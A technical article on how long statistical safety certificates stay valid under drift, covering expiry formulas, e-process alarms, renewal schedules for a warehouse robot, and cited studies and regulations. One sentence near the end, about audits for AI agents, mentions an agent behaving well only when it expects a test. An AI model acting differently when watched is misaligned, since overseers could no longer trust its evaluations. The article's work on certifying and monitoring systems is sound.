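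For the robot, subtracting θ = 0.01 from the tolerated risk of 2% leaves a limit of 1% for the stricter test. If the test permits no violations, it again takes 943 runs. The method's general sample-size formula, which uses Hoeffding's inequality, would require more than 47,000 runs.

The radius grows quickly, however. If people's positions shift by an average of one millimetre a week, a four-week-old run counts as clean only if the robot would have stayed safe with everyone up to 40 centimetres from where they actually stood. A robot with little clearance would fail most old runs, even if its present risk is low. New runs are likely to be cheaper for such a robot.

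### Counting drift instead of weeks

Few workplaces change at a constant rate. If the operator knows a separate limit on drift for each week, the certificate lasts until the weekly limits since its issue add up to ε_max − ε.

Suppose the robot's risk can rise by at most 0.1 percentage points a week in 44 ordinary weeks of the year and by 0.7 points a week in the eight busy weeks before the winter holidays. The limits add up to 10 percentage points a year. With a margin of one point, the operator needs about 10 certificates a year, one every ten weeks in ordinary times and one every ten days in the busy season. Over ten years, 100 certificates of 917 runs each require 91,700 runs.

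An operator who used the busy-season interval all year would need 364 certificates and 380,380 runs. An interval based on the average drift rate would be 5.2 weeks, again giving 100 certificates in total. But too few of them would fall in the busy season, when the risk could reach 4.6% before the next renewal.

The same rule covers sudden changes. If moving some shelves can raise the risk by at most 0.4 percentage points, the move uses up 40% of the margin at once. If it can raise the risk by 1.5 points, it invalidates any current certificate, and the robot has to pass a new test before it returns to work.

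Even if the operator doesn't know in advance when these changes will occur, a spending function can allocate δ by accumulated drift instead of elapsed weeks. If the operator plans for a total of 100 percentage points of drift in ten years, a certificate issued after one point of drift gets a hundredth of δ. If there is more drift than planned, the operator has to use a reserve, as for a deployment that runs longer than planned.

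Drift may also partly cancel out over time. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2025) describes the possible distance between old and current conditions as a power of the data's age. The power is one if drift has a fixed limit per period, and smaller if drift grows more slowly. Suppose the robot's risk can rise by at most 0.25√w percentage points in w weeks. A certificate at 1% then lasts 16 weeks instead of four.

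When drift grows with the square root of time, the best division of the tolerated risk also changes, to a third for the certificate and two thirds for drift. The operator can then renew every 28 weeks, which takes 19 certificates and 21,451 runs over ten years. This requires knowing the exponent of drift's growth as well as its rate. *Don't Look Back in Anger* assumes a known drift profile in its theory and suggests that users calibrate it by how well the resulting decisions perform, which gives an estimate of drift rather than an upper limit.

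### Repeated certification inside a controller

Trakas and colleagues apply the expiry rule many times a minute, in software that adjusts a robot's safety margin while the robot drives. A barrier function h is zero or positive wherever the robot is safe. Before each move, the software predicts the next value of h and allows the move only if the prediction minus a margin c is high enough. Afterward it measures the barrier loss, which is how far the actual value of h fell short of the prediction. The robot stays safe as long as no loss exceeds the margin.

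A large margin protects the robot but slows it down. Trakas and colleagues assume a known fallback margin, c_max, that covers every possible loss and always leaves the robot a permitted move. The software starts with c_max and looks for smaller margins that the next loss has at most an α₀ chance of exceeding, given everything that has happened so far. In the warehouse robot example, α₀ is the tolerated risk ε_max.

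For each candidate margin, the software runs an e-process against the hypothesis that this chance has been at least α throughout the test, where α is lower than α₀. It averages the evidence over five bet sizes and certifies the margin when the average reaches the threshold.

All the candidate margins in a test can share one error limit, because a larger margin never has a higher risk than a smaller one and never has less evidence for it. The proof can therefore consider only the largest margin whose risk has been too high since the test began. If any margin gets a false certificate, the evidence for this one must have reached the threshold too, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of that.

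#### From certificate to deployment

Under drift, a true certificate shows only that the risk was below α at some step of the test. Trakas and colleagues therefore use a bound d_t on how much the risk can have risen since any step of the test. It allows for changes in the robot's position, its commands and the random disturbances. The software may use a certificate only while

d_t ≤ α₀ − α.

The difference α₀ − α is the buffer for drift, as ε_max − ε is for the warehouse robot. The software keeps certificates that no longer meet this condition and rechecks them at every step, because d_t can fall when the robot returns to conditions like those of the test.

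A new test starts every K steps and runs alongside any unfinished ones. The logarithmic schedule sets the error limit δ_r for test r. At each step, the software uses the smallest margin that has a usable certificate, or the fallback if no margin has one.

The proof of the deployment guarantee starts from the union bound, which limits the chance of any false certificate to δ_1 + δ_2 + … = δ. Now suppose that no certificate is false and that the software uses a margin c < c_max at step t. At least one certificate for c is usable, and at some step of its test the risk of c was below α. The risk at step t is therefore below

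α + d_t ≤ α + (α₀ − α) = α₀.

If the software uses the fallback, the risk is zero. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk is at most α₀ at every step, however long the robot drives.

The warehouse operator also needs both a reliable limit on drift and a safe fallback for periods without a certificate. Stopping is an easy fallback for a robot, unless it would then block an emergency exit.

#### Results in a simulated maze

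Trakas and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot in a nine-metre-square maze with walls and cones. Random disturbances moved the robot by up to a centimetre per step, and their distribution changed over time. For the main results, they combined five settings, all with α₀ = 0.30, with four ways of calculating the drift bound, and ran each combination 200 times. The table shows results for the first setting (α = 0.25, δ = 0.20 and a new test every 50 steps) and the comparison methods.

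| Method | Average margin, as a share of the fallback | Steps that violated the barrier condition | Runs in which the risk ever exceeded α₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback margin throughout | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Certificates, loosest drift bound | 0.97 | 0.1% | 0% |
| Certificates, drift bound adapted to nearby obstacles | 0.97 | 0.2% | 0% |
| Certificates, drift bound adapted to changes in clearance | 0.62 | 4.8% | 0% |
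| Certificates, tightest drift bound | 0.52 | 7.4% | 0% |
| Quantile tracking | 0.50 | 8.0% | 65.5% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 0.22 | 15.8% | 99.5% |

With certificates, the risk did not exceed α₀ in any run of the five settings. Zero exceedances in 200 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%. The highest rate of false certificates was 2.5% of runs, in a setting that permitted 20%. The two adaptive methods did much worse by this measure because they are designed to keep the long-run average of exceedances near α₀, not the risk at each step.

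A tighter drift bound, which needs no extra data, let the robot use about half the fallback margin and shortened the average trip from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds. Trips averaged 51.2 seconds with quantile tracking, so the guarantee added almost no time once the engineers had carefully worked out the geometry of drift. Most of the benefit disappeared with the loosest bound.

Lowering α from 0.25 to 0.20 doubles the drift buffer but makes certificates harder to get. With the loosest drift bound, the average margin fell from 0.97 to 0.82 of the fallback, and with the tightest it rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The best division therefore depends on the drift bound, whereas the simple formula for the warehouse robot puts it at one half whatever the drift rate. The results probably differ because the buffer here has to cover the test itself as well as the time after it.

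An α₀ of 0.30 is a weak requirement. Trakas and colleagues derive an upper limit on the chance of leaving the safe region within a given number of steps, and in the first setting that limit reaches 100% at step 12, or 2.4 seconds into the trip. Every robot with certificates reached the goal without touching an obstacle, but this result doesn't follow from the theorem. A wider set of simulations, which also included a corridor, covered 3,000 combinations of settings, drift bounds and environments. In 5.13% of the combinations, all with α₀ at or below 0.25, the risk exceeded its limit in at least one run. A few such runs are compatible with the guarantee, under which they can occur with probability δ.

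#### How often to start a test

The main results never vary the test period alone, because the settings with tests every 10 or 100 steps also have a different δ from those with tests every 50. A separate comparison varies only the period, with α = 0.25 and δ = 0.10. With the drift bound adapted to clearance, the average margin was 0.66 of the fallback for tests every 10 or 50 steps, 0.76 for every 100, 0.84 for every 200 and 0.88 for a single test.

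The expiry rule explains this pattern. The distribution of disturbances could change by at most 0.0005 per step, so a buffer of 0.05 is guaranteed to cover only the first 100 steps after a test starts. If tests start every 100 steps, each certificate expires just as the next test begins, and the robot must use the fallback until that test finishes. Starting tests every 50 steps closes most of the gap. Starting them every 10 steps brought no further gain because it also divides the error budget among five times as many tests.

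With the tightest drift bound, the margin stayed between 0.55 and 0.56 for every test period. For a margin of half the fallback, this bound counts only a third of the change in disturbances, because many directions of disturbance don't bring the robot closer to an obstacle. If nothing else changes, the buffer then lasts about 300 steps. The whole trip takes roughly 260, so one certificate is enough and the renewal schedule hardly matters.

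Drift can also be too fast for any test schedule. When Trakas and colleagues made the disturbances change ten times faster in a setting with a buffer of 0.10, the average margin rose back to the fallback's. At that rate, the buffer lasts only 20 steps. The second test needs at least 26 steps to produce a certificate, even if no loss exceeds the margin, so the certificate expires before the software can use it. Starting tests more often can't help, because every later test has a smaller error limit and takes at least as long.

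Ignoring drift makes the margins small again, but the guarantee does not hold. When Trakas and colleagues set the drift allowance to zero, the risk exceeded α₀ in 5.5% of maze runs and 16% of corridor runs at the original drift rate, and in 12% and 20% at the faster one. With a quarter of the calculated allowance, the risk never exceeded α₀ at the original rate, but it still did in 1.5% of runs in each environment at the faster rate.

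## Setting the interval when the drift rate is unknown

Without some limit on change, no interval, however short, guarantees a level of risk between certificates. Suppose two warehouses produce identical data until Monday evening, when both robots receive a 1% certificate. Overnight, staff in one warehouse move the packing stations, and its robot's risk jumps to 30%, while the other warehouse stays as it is. Any rule that sets the interval from Monday's data sets the same one for both, so the robot in the changed warehouse spends the whole interval at 30%.

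A short interval limits how long the danger lasts. If the risk jumps to 3% per run just after a renewal, a robot that makes 1,000 runs a week violates its constraint about 120 times before the next renewal if renewals are four weeks apart, and about 1,560 times if they are a year apart.

### A fixed calendar

An operator who renews on fixed dates is assuming a drift limit, even if it is unwritten. For the robot's 1% certificates, renewed every four weeks, that limit is the 0.25 percentage points a week given earlier. If the assumption is wrong, the schedule limits only how long the exposure lasts.

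The operator knows the number of renewals in advance and can give each one an equal share of the confidence budget. However, many tests are wasted in quiet periods. If the warehouse hardly changes in ten years, most of the 130 tests, each of 943 runs, only confirm what was already known.

Reliability engineers have a standard way to balance these costs for equipment whose failures stay hidden until someone inspects it. Suppose a test costs c, jumps occur λ times a week on average, and each week of undetected danger costs h. If jumps are rare, each lasts about half an interval before a test reveals it. With an interval of T weeks, the weekly cost is about

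c/T + hλT/2,

which is smallest at T = √(2c/(λh)). If the robot's risk jumps once in two years and a week of undetected danger is as costly as 10,000 test runs, the best interval is 4.4 weeks. Jumps four times as frequent would halve it. The formula minimises an expected cost and guarantees nothing about the risk in any particular week. It also needs a jump rate, which the operator may not have.

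### Renewal when an alarm sounds

An operator can instead leave the certificate in force until the robot's own record shows too many violations. This requires sensors that report violations soon after they happen, and dangerous changes must cause enough violations to be noticed.

The obvious alarm, an e-process that starts at 1 on the first day, can be slow to detect a rise in risk after a long safe period. Suppose it triples after each violation and shrinks by 2% (a factor of 0.97/0.99) after each clean run, which is a fair bet against a risk of 1%. After a year at a risk of 0.1%, its value would be so low that, if the risk then jumped to 3%, it would take about 76 weeks just to get back to 1.

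The remedy is to start a new bet of one unit before every run and add up all the bets. While the risk stays at or below 1%, the expected total grows by at most one unit per run. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches A, the average number of runs before a false alarm, called the average run length, is at least A. *E-detectors* (2022) develops such alarms for data whose distribution is unknown both before and after the change. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes them as the first with a provable average run length for many such problems.

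With A = 520,000, the robot's operator can expect at least ten years between false alarms. The table gives an upper limit on the average delay after a sudden change.

| Risk after the change | Average delay, at most | Violations in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 160 runs, about a day | 16 |
| 3% | 1,080 runs, about eight days | 33 |
| 2% | 7,200 runs, about seven weeks | 145 |
| 1.5% | No useful limit | No useful limit |

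This bet loses on average when the risk is below about 1.8%, so a slow rise that stays below that level may never trigger the alarm. A bet aimed at smaller increases would detect such a rise sooner but would react more slowly to large jumps.

Even if false alarms average ten years apart, one may well occur within ten years. To keep the chance of that at or below 1%, the operator needs A = 52 million, which raises the limit on the delay at 3% from 1,080 runs to about 1,430. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) also notes that limiting the chance of a false alarm, instead of the average run length, often slows detection.

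Each alarm, even a false one, stops the robot and leads to a new test that needs its own share of the confidence budget. A false alarm can't make a certificate wrong. With A = 5,200, the delay limit at 3% falls to about 730 runs, but a robot at exactly 1% could cause 100 false alarms in ten years. An operator who had budgeted for only 130 certificates would then run out. Setting aside 100 extra shares from the start prevents this and lengthens each zero-failure test from 943 runs to only 1,000.

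Some alarms monitor the inputs, such as traffic in the aisles, instead of the violations. They can go off before a violation occurs, but harmless changes also set them off. *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) makes this point about forecasting models, where a detected change in the data does not always mean that retraining will help.

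### Estimating the drift rate

Engineers can estimate the drift rate from past drift and put the estimate into the expiry formula. An unlucky sample can make the estimate wrong, so it needs its own share of the 0.01 error budget. Giving it 0.002 raises each of the 130 tests from 943 runs to 965, which is a small increase. If the engineers update the estimate every year, each update needs a share.

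Certificates alone give little information about drift. If two 1% certificates issued four weeks apart are both true, the risk was at most one percentage point higher on the later date. That is an average rise of at most 0.25 points a week, which is the limit the calendar already assumed. The risk could also have risen and fallen again between the two dates.

No error share covers the inference from past drift to future drift. Even if every week has the same independent chance of a jump, a year without one doesn't show that jumps are rare. At 99% confidence, the weekly chance could still be as high as 8.5%, which would make the chance of at least one jump in the next year 99%. After ten years without a jump, the corresponding chance for the next year could still be as high as 37%. A weekly chance of 8.5% shortens the best interval in the inspection formula from 4.4 weeks to about a week and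 a half. Real jumps also need not follow a constant rate, since a company may reorganise its warehouse because nothing has changed for years.

### Combining a calendar, an alarm and a fallback

Scheduled renewal and the alarm fail in different ways, so it makes sense to use both. The operator sets a longest permitted interval, runs the alarm between renewals, and switches the robot to a safe fallback as soon as the alarm sounds, the certificate expires or a renewal test fails. The robot stays in the fallback until it passes a test on fresh data.

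| Rule | What the operator assumes | Use of the budget | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | Drift between renewals stays within the margin | A known number of equal shares | Needless tests in quiet periods, and jumps that last until the next renewal |
| Alarm only | Violations are visible quickly and rise clearly after a dangerous change | One share per alarm, so the number is unknown | Detection delay, false alarms, and slow drift that never sets off the alarm |
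| Combination | The alarm works, and the fallback is safe whatever has changed | Equal shares for the calendar and a reserve for alarms | Exposure until the alarm or the next renewal, and more frequent stops |

Combining calendar renewals with an alarm still can't guarantee a risk of at most 2% at every moment. If drift is slow except for occasional jumps, the calendar renewals cover the slow drift and the alarm shortens the exposure after a jump. The fallback needs the most scrutiny because it has to be safe in conditions that nobody has measured yet, and an older version of the robot's software may not be safe there.

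### Evidence from simulations

Most of the experiments deal with retraining models rather than renewing certificates, but the question of timing is much the same. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes Drift2Act, a system that monitors an image classifier for changes in its inputs, confidence and calibration, and estimates what kind of drift is under way. It also requests correct labels for a small random sample of recent images and uses them to compute an upper bound on the recent error rate. If the bound is at most 20%, Drift2Act may continue with corrections that take few resources. If the bound is higher, it hands cases over to people and schedules either a rollback to an earlier version or retraining.

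The simulations used three streams of images: tissue slides from several hospitals, pictures in several styles, and photographs with artificial drift. Labels arrived 50 steps late and cost 0.05 units each, while retraining cost 12 units. The scheduled alternative retrained every 1,200 steps. A violation is a step at which the deployed system's error rate exceeds 20%.

| Method | Slides: violations, cost | Styles: violations, cost | Artificial drift: violations, cost |
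|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm with no action | 46, 3.2 | 63, 4.1 | 52, 2.6 |
| Scheduled retraining | 9, 41.5 | 14, 45.0 | 10, 36.0 |
| Adapting at every step | 3, 58.0 | 6, 64.0 | 4, 52.0 |
| Drift2Act without the error bound | 7, 18.7 | 11, 22.5 | 8, 16.8 |
| Drift2Act | 0, 24.6 | 1, 29.8 | 0, 21.2 |

Drift2Act had far fewer violations than scheduled retraining and cost about 60% as much. It detected changes after 15 to 24 steps, while scheduled retraining took 25 to 40. When labels for the slides arrived 100 steps late instead of 50, recovery took 78 steps instead of 62, and there was one violation.

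There is good reason to doubt these numbers, because they conflict with the paper's own formula and definitions. By the formula, a sample of 64 labels, the most that Drift2Act requests at once, leaves a margin of error of at least 0.31. The bound would then exceed 20% even if the classifier made no mistakes, and the system would have to hand over cases constantly. At a penalty of 0.3 units a step, this would add up to 360 units over 1,200 steps, more than ten times the reported totals. The results probably come from a less strict bound than the one in the proof. By the definitions, a recovery time of 62 steps should mean 62 steps above the limit, yet the table reports no violations.

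Even a valid bound of this kind would react slowly, because it covers an average over 1,024 past steps. If the error rate jumped from 5% to 50%, the average would take 342 steps to pass 20%, and the label delay would add another 50. Fast detection must therefore come from the monitors that need no labels, which carry no guarantee.

The comparison also includes only one schedule. A fairer test would give the calendar schedule as many interventions as the adaptive method, to separate the effect of timing from the effect of intervening more or less often. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) includes this control in its protocol.

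Other results are less favourable to alarms. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested a monitoring loop on 60 simulated streams for each type of drift and 30 without drift. The loop used fewer resources than periodic retraining when the stream did not degrade the model. When drift did degrade the model, which is the case that matters for safety, the loop reacted "late and little", and methods that only adjusted the decision threshold did better. Counting retrainings can hide this weakness. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) measures efficiency by how few batches of data lead to retraining, so a model that never retrains gets the best efficiency score.

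### How quickly old licences go bad

In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) study a case closer to certificates. Surrogate models predict the results of expensive experiments so that researchers can choose promising candidates without testing them all. To license a model, Ma and Zhao repeatedly let it pick the best of 100 candidates and measure the true value of its choice. After 120 such checks, they state a minimum value that the model's choices should fall below at most 20% of the time.

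They then mixed more weak candidates into the supply. They measured the resulting drift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions assign to the same event. The test used twelve models that choose designs for neural networks, and the true quality of every design was already known.

| Drift distance | Worst-case limit on misses | Misses under the old licence | Misses after renewal |
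|---|---|---|---|
| 0.033 | 100% | 7–18% | 6–18% |
| 0.098 | 100% | 6–19% | 6–15% |
| 0.197 | 100% | 7–22% | 6–16% |
| 0.393 | 100% | 8–27% | 6–12% |

The worst-case limit is 20% plus 100 times the drift distance, because the model chooses among 100 candidates and any of them might come from the changed part of the supply. This limit exceeds 100% once the distance passes 0.008. In the experiment, misses under the old licences first exceeded the 20% ceiling at a distance of about 0.2, roughly 25 times as far. All 48 renewals, one for each model at each distance, brought the misses back under the ceiling and required another 120 checks.

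An operator who relied on the worst-case limit would renew far too often for this kind of drift. But the drift was mild because a few more weak candidates rarely change the result when a model picks the best of 100. Drift elsewhere could do much more damage if it added candidates that look better than they are. The 48 renewals also came from only twelve models and were not a sequence over time, so they don't test a deployment-wide budget.

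Ma and Zhao conclude that a licence should lapse whenever drift occurs, because nobody can observe the drift distance in practice. An operator who can't see drift can't tell when to apply this rule, so a calendar or an alarm has to trigger the lapse.

### Renewal rules in practice

Laboratories that recalibrate measuring instruments have the same problem, since scales and thermometers drift at rates that aren't known exactly. *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007), published by ILAC and OIML, the international bodies for laboratory accreditation and legal metrology, includes a "staircase" method that lengthens the interval after an instrument passes comfortably and shortens it after a failure. This method adapts well to gradual wear but is risky when sudden changes are possible. If the robot's operator started with a four-week interval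 and doubled it after every pass, the fifth certificate would be issued at week 60 and last 64 weeks.

According to OIML's *Revision of D 10* (2022), the 2022 edition of the guidelines added a note that lists calibration periodicity, process control and intermediate checks as ways to keep measurements traceable to a standard. A laboratory that uses all three calibrates on a schedule and monitors its measurements between calibrations.

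European law combines time limits with reviews of changes. Article 44 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 44 Certificates*, limits certificates from independent assessors to five years. The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification of a high-risk system. These obligations are not yet in force. The 2026 amendments, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

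Emergo by UL's *Europe legislates more formal notified body processes and timelines* describes EU medical device rules that also include both recertification and reviews of substantial changes. An assessor has 30 days to decide whether a planned change needs further assessment, 90 more to do that assessment and 20 to issue the supplementary certificate.

AI developers have used similar combinations. In 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months' worth of further fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set a goal of assessing models after a sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning progress.

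These change-based triggers respond to changes in the product. If a warehouse company moves its shelves, the robot itself hasn't been modified, so none of these triggers applies, and a five-year limit is far too long to catch the effect. The operator also needs to monitor the environment for changes.

Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes a stricter regime for AI agents that trade, sign contracts or manage money. An agent's certified robustness scores shrink exponentially with time, and it loses permissions as they fall. Random audits become more likely the longer an agent has gone without one, and any change to its weights cancels its certification. The proposal is untested. As with a fixed renewal interval, someone still has to choose the decay rate, which amounts to guessing the drift rate. Unlike scheduled tests, the random audits keep an agent from behaving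 well only when it expects a test.

### Choosing a rule

An operator with no reliable drift rate can proceed as follows:

1. Look for a limit on drift that follows from how the site works, such as a fixed layout or a speed limit. If one exists, use the expiry formula.
2. List the events that could break that limit, such as new shelving or a new packing station. Cancel the certificate before each of them.
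3. Choose the longest interval by asking how long an undetected change would be bearable.
4. Set an alarm on real violations, and work out its delay for the changes that matter most.
5. Reserve budget shares for alarms, listed events and failed tests, as well as for the calendar.
6. Test the fallback before relying on it.

Suppose the robot's operator tolerates a risk of 2%, certifies at 1% every four weeks and uses the alarm with A = 520,000. The budget has 230 equal shares, 130 for scheduled renewals and 100 in reserve. Each renewal test permits two violations in 1,483 simulator runs. The engineers update the simulator before each test. If the alarm sounds, the robot stops and staff move the goods by hand.

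During the first year, the risk rises from 0.05% to 0.10%. By week 52, the robot has earned 14 certificates and failed one test by chance, so the operator has used 15 shares. The past drift rate appears to be 0.001 percentage points a week. If the operator used that rate in the expiry formula, the next certificate would last 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years.

In week 54, the company opens a new packing station and the risk jumps to 3%. If the violations come at an even pace, the nineteenth triggers the alarm on the fifth day, after about 630 runs. With the four-week calendar alone, the robot would have kept running for two weeks, with about 60 violations, and with yearly renewal for 50 weeks, with about 1,500. The engineers add the packing station to the simulator, slow the robot down near it and use a sixteenth share to test the new version.

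If the risk had jumped only to 1.5%, the alarm would probably not have gone off. The risk would still have been below the tolerated 2%, but the robot's chance of passing the renewal test in week 56 would have been less than one in a million. If the operator had put new packing stations on the list of events, the robot would have stopped before this one opened, and none of the 19 violations would have happened.
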